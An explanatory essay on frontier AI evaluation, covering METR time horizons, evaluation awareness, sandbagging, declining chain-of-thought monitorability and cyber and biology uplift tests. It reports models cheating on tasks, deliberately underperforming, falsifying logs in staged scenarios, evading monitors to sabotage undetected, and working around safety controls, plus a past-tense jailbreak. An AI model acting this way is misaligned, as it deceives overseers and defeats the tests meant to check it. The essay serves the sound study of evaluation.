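A benchmark percentage doesn't show how hard the questions were. METR tried to solve this by measuring ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its chart of this trend became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

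METR first collects human baselines by paying skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

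The AI agent then attempts every task, six times each in the current version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the probability of success from the length of the task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so a step from one hour to two counts the same as a step from four to eight. One way to write it is

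P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, for example, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, rounds the first figure to 4 hours 50 minutes.) The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so the natural logarithms of the odds, or logits, are 0 and 1.39. The slope is therefore 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.4 logits per doubling, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve predicts 60% success on tasks half as long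 as the 50% horizon and 40% on tasks twice as long.

Because the slope is so gentle, the choice of success rate matters a great deal. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. A company that needs reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon, though the curve may understate the improvement there. METR (2026) points out that a curve with only two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves on long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even if it does no worse on short ones.

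The curve is even less trustworthy at higher success rates. The same two figures for Opus 4.5 would imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, though people often misread it as the length of time for which an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than humans when they succeed. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

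### How precise the horizons are

The uncertainty around a single horizon is large. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. One reason is that few tasks are the right length. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Many of those tasks involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, areas in which AI companies were already trying hard to improve their models.

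The choice of tasks also affects the result. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, which suggests that those intervals were wide enough to reflect METR's uncertainty.

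The human times contain errors too. METR's original analysis treats the length of each task as exactly known, even if only a few people attempted it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR suspects an error in the opposite direction, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

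Even so, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every recorded human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the rate of growth would stay the same. The chart is therefore a better guide to the speed of progress than to the ability of any one model. The trend could still be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

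Doubling the length of a task may not always add the same amount of difficulty. METR assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve instead. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid doubling within the 2-to-30-minute range would be weak evidence that progress will continue at the same speed beyond it.

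Horizons on METR's tasks also seem to be much longer than horizons in everyday research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The drop from 46% to 35% over one doubling of length is about 0.46 logits, close to the slope for Opus 4.5, so METR's curve may have roughly the right shape for real work. But OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, while METR's tests had put the best public model at 16 hours or more by May.

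Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimates that agents reach this rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that METR-style projections are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from the definition of task length, because a specialist who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Naam's benchmark figures are also projections from a general capability index, not measured horizons. But METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

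### Where the method gave out in 2026

METR can locate a 50% horizon only if it has enough tasks that are shorter and longer than that horizon. Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took humans eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even in the larger set, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% where there is almost no data, so small choices in the analysis can change the estimated horizon a lot. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curve, and the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. On 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

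GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June. In METR's tests a model cheats when it breaks the rules or exploits a loophole to pass. Reviewers look for this with language models, keyword searches and their own reading. METR (2026) detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimated horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

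- As failures, which is METR's normal rule: about 11.3 hours. This treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated, though it might have succeeded honestly.
- Left out of the analysis: about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR lost the data for several of its longest tasks this way, and these are the tasks that matter most for a strong model.
- As successes: more than 270 hours. This credits the model with work that it did not do.

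The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the normal rule put Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, while the other figures would have put it far ahead of both. R&D World reported METR as saying that none of the figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. METR was right to publish all of them, because a reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would have no reason to doubt it.

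METR has since used other kinds of evidence. For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities on five tasks and asked whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Five tasks are too few for precise statistics, but a task like this can distinguish between strong models because it has no fixed maximum score.

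METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models were weaker on work that calls for judgement. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. Human scoring lets METR test work that no program can mark, but it takes far more time per attempt, so evaluators who rely on it will usually have fewer results and wider intervals.

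## Can a model be tested if it can tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. Most other kinds of measurement don't have this problem. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives the example of a crash test, in which the car can't tell that it is being tested. Some Volkswagen cars did pollute less during tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. Testing people is a closer parallel. Inspectors often arrive unannounced because staff behave better when they expect a visit.

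Awareness damages propensity tests most, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently in ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it has recognised a test, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Capability tests are less vulnerable because a model can't fake the solution to a hard problem, although it may cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks. A model can also fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. This matters most when a high score would oblige the developer to add safeguards.

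### How well models recognise tests

An early sign that models can recognize tests came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus was asked to find a particular sentence in a long text. It wrote that someone might have put the sentence there as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests.

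The models' answers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Li and colleagues report that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

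Li and colleagues, from the research group LASR Labs and AISI, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from tests. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it seemed to arise from a genuine need, and calculated the share of answers that pointed to a test. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The 0.89 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.83 because the transcripts and questions differed.

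The study also found a source of error in its own method. Six models rated how closely real transcripts from each of the six resembled real use, and all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts highest. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none, so some of what looks like awareness of tests is a reaction to writing style.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the model answers honestly. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1%. It cites another in which models' stated awareness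 of being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

The question became urgent when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated auditor, a model that runs staged scenarios with the model under test, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because it suspected a test. In AISI's scenarios, it mentioned the possibility of a test in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But it did no better than earlier models when AISI asked it directly to tell tests from real use, so it was probably just more willing to mention its suspicions.

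Apollo Research found that the model it tested referred unambiguously to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. It found no strategic deception in any of its tasks, while comparison models had shown rates of up to 12%. In some cases the model was more honest when its reasoning mentioned a test, and Apollo could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the low rate of deception.

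Suppose evaluators run 100 staged scenarios and see no deception. If all the runs count, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of deception is below 3%. But if the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs in which it failed to recognise the test are informative. If it recognised the test in 58 runs, the limit rises to about 7%. If it recognised the test in 90, the limit is about 26%. Evaluators can't say which limit applies because they don't know how often the model recognised the test without saying so.

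Anthropic called the result an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic, but it still considered the model generally safe. Sonnet 4.5 had behaved much the same in tests as in trial use by staff and outside partners. It also tended to voice suspicion in scenarios that a human reader would have found suspicious, and made no such remark in many subtler ones. These are good reasons to doubt that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, though trial use is unlikely to include the extreme situations that the tests were designed to simulate.

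Apollo Research and OpenAI traced the origin of such remarks in a joint study. They examined OpenAI's o3 model at several points in an experimental training run that rewarded it for solving hard tasks and came before any safety training. At each point they tested the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in scenarios and counted how often it wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the run included no training on alignment scenarios. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the rate stayed at zero on capability tests.

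In one scenario, the model reasoned more about the evaluation as the run went on when researchers told it that a high score would block its release, but not when they told it that a low score would, so it had not simply become suspicious of everything. Awareness also did not reliably produce good behaviour. In several scenarios, the model reasoned more and more about who might be grading it but kept misbehaving at about the same rate. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* cites the finding that explicit reasoning about tests can reduce covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them.

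Later safety training made the results harder to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of the experimental run and the released model. Written reasoning about graders and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers said they could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

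### Experiments that suppress awareness

Anthropic has tried to measure the effect of test awareness by reducing it inside the model. Researchers record the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. They do this for pairs of prompts, such as one that presents a scenario as fiction and another that presents it as real. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". The researchers then weaken the activations along that direction, run the behavioural tests again and compare the results.

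- Claude Sonnet 4.5: the model mentioned tests less often, and suppression sometimes increased misbehaviour, according to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*.
- Claude Opus 4.6: Anthropic found modest increases in cooperation with misuse and limited effects on other tests, in a passage quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*.
- Claude Mythos Preview: cooperation with misuse rose again, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, adds that misbehaviour stayed below the normal rates of two earlier Claude models.
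- Claude Opus 4.7: the effect on deception was slightly larger than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called it modest.

If a model behaved well only to satisfy evaluators, suppressing its awareness of being tested should have sharply increased deception. It did not, which is evidence against that worst case but doesn't rule it out. thezvi notes that suppression reduced spoken awareness in Opus 4.6 but had little effect on unspoken awareness, so the true effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case suppression removes a skill the model would also use with real customers. thezvi replies that this shouldn't be hard to check.

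### Sandbagging

Evaluators have evidence that some models deliberately underperform in staged scenarios. Apollo saw Sonnet 4.5 do so when the scenario contained clues that developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored high. In a similar OpenAI scenario, the rate of deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% of attempts at the end of o3's experimental run to 10.8% in the released version. It is much less clear whether anyone could detect this behaviour in a real test.

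*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at AISI that tested this. One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3. Two were sandbaggers, which scored at least 10 percentage points lower on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password showed that they still had the ability. The other three were honest but had odd, harmless habits. A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers.

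In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, because they accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

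One very useful result of the exercise was that training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance, while training on other tasks did not. The method is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, because it sometimes improved the honest models too. A higher score afterwards therefore doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use the method routinely before dangerous-capability tests.

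It is unclear how far the result extends to real sandbagging. The first team trained its models directly to underperform. A model that underperforms for its own reasons might be harder to restore to full performance, or easier to catch because it writes those reasons down. Ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of testers are too few to estimate a detection rate. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas evaluators may have no correct answers to train a model on for tasks that no human can yet do.

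This makes developers' own checks look weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that another model read 800 transcripts from biological, chemical and cyber tests and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. That is evidence against careless or obvious sandbagging, but reading transcripts was also one of the methods that misled AISI's testers.

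### Are evaluators losing the ability to test models?

Much of this evidence comes from a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that it reveals less about misbehaviour when it occurs. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. According to the card's text in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company found a decrease in its standard tests too, not only in tests that encouraged the model to hide something.

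When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag, and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text. It also reported that Astra scored better than Sol on alignment tests and was less likely to break security rules. But evaluators now have less information to check whether a good score reflects good intentions.

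Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that NPR quoted that models are now so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen takes the more hopeful view that current models do not cheat for the sake of a long-term goal.

Selsam's claim is well supported for staged tests of behaviour, but too strong for evaluation in general. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, note that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested as significant and not always put into words. However, the best score for recognising tests is still well short of perfect, and a model that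 completes a difficult attack has shown that it can, whether or not it suspects a test. Mythos 5.1 also mentioned being tested at a rate in line with earlier models, although unspoken awareness could have grown without changing that rate.

The best support for Mallen comes from real work, where there is no test to recognise. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 during internal use and found that it worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In those cases it was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic also found no sandbagging and no long-running deception. But it describes Mythos 5.1 as among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which is weak evidence that monitors could miss something. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because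 of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Mallen is probably right about current models. A model with a hidden long-term goal would have to show no sign of it in internal use, in the suppression experiments or in the activations researchers have read, and nothing yet suggests that any model is that consistent. Mallen also told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results hold outside the test settings. If models' written reasoning keeps getting less informative, evaluators would have weaker grounds for saying that the next models behave well, even if they behave just as well as current ones.

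### What evaluators can do

One remedy is to build tests from real usage. An evaluator takes a real conversation, removes the model's last reply and has the new model write another, so the test keeps the request, tone and untidiness of real work. OpenAI used a similar method to simulate more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Models seem to reason about graders only rarely in real use. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

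Replaying real conversations does not fully hide that a model is being tested. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations and found that the original model's style still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model being tested, which a developer can usually supply but an outsider often can't. Ordinary traffic also contains few of the situations that worry safety researchers most, such as a chance to sabotage a rival system, so evaluators still have to invent them. Even so, replay is probably the most convincing test available before release for common kinds of work.

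Reading a model's internal representations could reveal awareness that the model never mentions. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts to find a "test or real" direction in six openly available models. At each model's best layer, this direction separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test (the correlation was below 0.19). A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one. However, the internal signal may partly reflect the difference in style between benchmark questions and everyday chat.

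Anthropic has a more detailed method that turns activations into descriptions in ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 supported a user over many months and responded well to the user's dependence on it. Nobody mentioned grading, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a graded exercise. In other cases, the model represented the situation as fake and took a forbidden action anyway. Anthropic did not consider any of these cases a sign of serious misalignment. The cases came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts already marked as concerning, so they can't show how common silent awareness is. The descriptions can also be wrong, and few outsiders can check them without access to the model's internals. In AISI's exercise, readings of activations correctly identified one sandbagging model but also cast suspicion on honest models. For now,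 such readings are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for determining whether a model is safe.

Monitoring after release avoids the problem of realism because the work is real. It can also find behaviour that is too rare to show up reliably in a test. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time, but a million real conversations should contain about 100 examples. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited internal use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI now monitors all the work Astra does with tools for outside customers.

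Monitoring works less well when a model's reasoning becomes less informative, because misbehaviour is then harder to recognise. Developers could train models not to reason about tests and graders, but OpenAI warns that this might only teach them to avoid detection. A model may also behave well only because it can tell that it is always monitored. Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, when it may already have harmed someone. A limited release reduces that harm, provided that the developer is willing to stop when the monitors find a problem. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, built new tests from the failures and restored access to a limited group.

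## Do test results predict harm outside the test?

A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evaluation gap".

Benchmarks often overstate how useful a model is, because real work is messier than a test, and they can also miss harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Other failures come from inputs that nobody thought to test. For example, some models that refused a harmful request answered it when someone rephrased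 it in the past tense.

Better tests would narrow the gap but wouldn't close it, because harm also depends on people and systems outside the model.

### From a score to a risk estimate

Suppose a test shows that a model can do something dangerous. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, this says little about when the model would attempt it, how reliably it would succeed, or whether its surroundings would allow serious consequences. To estimate the risk of misuse, an evaluator needs to know about five things:

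- Ability: whether the model can do the task. Evaluators measure this directly.
- Access: whether someone who means harm can get the model's help despite its safeguards. Developers measure part of this. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Intent: how many people would try. No model test can measure this, so it rests on judgement, intelligence reports and past crimes.
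- Remaining obstacles: what the attacker still has to do, such as buying materials or learning laboratory skills. Uplift studies measure some of this.
- Defences: whether somebody would notice and stop the attack. Until recently, most tests left defenders out.

A simple way to combine them is

added successful attacks = N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − d)

where N is the number of attempts, a is the share of attackers who get the model's help, p₁ and p₀ are their chances of overcoming the obstacles with and without it, and d is the chance that defenders stop them. A mistake in any one term matters as much as a mistake in any other. If nobody knows N to within a factor of ten, a very precise measurement of the model's ability still leaves the risk uncertain by a factor of ten.

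An attacker's chance of success depends on more than the measured refusal rate. A refusal rate of 91.5% means 8.5% of requests got through. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI restricts accounts it considers high-risk, so the true chance could be much lower. It could also be higher for an attacker who knows which tricks work.

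Other industries have narrowed similar gaps by comparing test results with what happened later. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of an American database of medical device failures. Its reports revealed that some devices worked less well for certain racial groups, which led to new guidelines on who should take part in pre-approval trials. Bengio and colleagues find that incident reporting in AI is too limited to show how well current safety practices work.

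### Biology: a trial with beginners

Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked individually in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers chose 77 of them at random to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

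The participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials themselves. The core sequence was three tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

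Other results were slightly more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

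The participants' records point to possible reasons why the models helped less than the written tests had suggested. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

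The trial was also much less informative than its designers had hoped. They had expected AI to raise completion of the core sequence from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of about 2.1. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a ratio of about 2.3. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the combined analysis, the estimated ratio for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which includes both predictions. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect from the models it tested, but it can't distinguish a useful amount of help from none.

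It is even less conclusive about the models of 2026. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer of the sequence analysis errors that held participants back, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. A determined group could practise for longer or give the model better tools. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, whereas a real attacker would have to find materials and combine all the steps. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

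This kind of evidence goes out of date quickly because trials take months and models change during that time. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a similar trial for AISI, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges with or without AI. The trial ended in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Developers could shorten the delay by preparing a trial in advance and starting it as soon as a new model is ready, but an eight-week laboratory trial would still hold back a release for a long time.

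### Cyber: from undefended networks to hardened ones

Cybersecurity is easier to test because evaluators can build the target and let a model attack it. "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company, tests much more of what an attacker must do to cause harm than a written test could. However, the model starts inside an undefended network, so Mythos Preview's completions in April and May show that it could overcome some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, but not that it could break in or get past defences.

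The AI Security Institute (AISI) predicted in April that undefended networks would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It built a harder network called Zero Energy and published the first results on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as that of a fictional research company, with three separate groups of Windows systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI had not planted any route for an attacker to find. The goal was to take control of the research systems.

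Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Wilson interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 76% to 100% and applies only to this one network. AISI had spent five months building the test and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so money would be a small obstacle for an attacker with access to such a model.

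The result still doesn't measure the chance of a successful attack on a real company. AISI tested the models without their safeguards. No security team watched the network, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve the results.

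Active defence could make AI attacks much less successful. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without a defender and 0–55% with one. In one military scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a simulated company, it only slowed the attacker down and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. A score from an undefended network therefore probably overstates the danger to an organisation with a good security team.

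Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The simulation also had no security team, which matters less for the many organisations that don't have one either.

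### Why a failure seldom shows safety

A model can fail a test because of weak elicitation, or because of an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

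A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when elicitation is better. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and that a model without it would always fail their test, so a pass would prove that the model has it. If weak elicitation means that a capable model would pass only 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 29%. If a capable model would pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 5%.

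A model's failure is most reassuring when the test is easier than the real task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy even though it faced no defenders, which is good evidence that it could not have beaten a similar network with a security team, at least with the same harness and budget. A success proves only the ability that the test measured. For example, high scores on written biology tests did not show that beginners could use the models' knowledge in a laboratory.

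The clearest successes are against real targets. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra found several zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's makers) in widely used software and mobile devices. These flaws exist outside the test, though an attacker would still need to reach a vulnerable system and avoid detection.

Because failures prove so little, developers have begun to add safeguards when they cannot show that a model is safe, instead of waiting for proof that it is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after tests could not rule out that new models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. The case for this policy is that the possible harm is enormous and conclusive proof may be impossible, since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon.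 But if no practical test can rule out the danger, every new model will need the safeguards and the tests will no longer affect that decision. Models will also refuse more questions from legitimate researchers. The policy is sensible while the burden of safeguards is small compared with the possible harm, but developers should say whether they have found a danger or only failed to exclude one.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. CB-1 covers help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with new kinds that could do far more damage. A trial with beginners is relevant to CB-1 but provides little evidence about CB-2, where the worry is what a model could add to the work of experts. Deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 therefore depends more on judgement.

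OpenAI had stronger evidence when it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. According to Fortune (2026), this level means Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight under the right conditions. In an OpenAI test built from 20 serious vulnerabilities, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI limited the release because of concerns about hacking. The tests showed that Astra had this ability, but OpenAI still had to judge how many people could safely have access to it.

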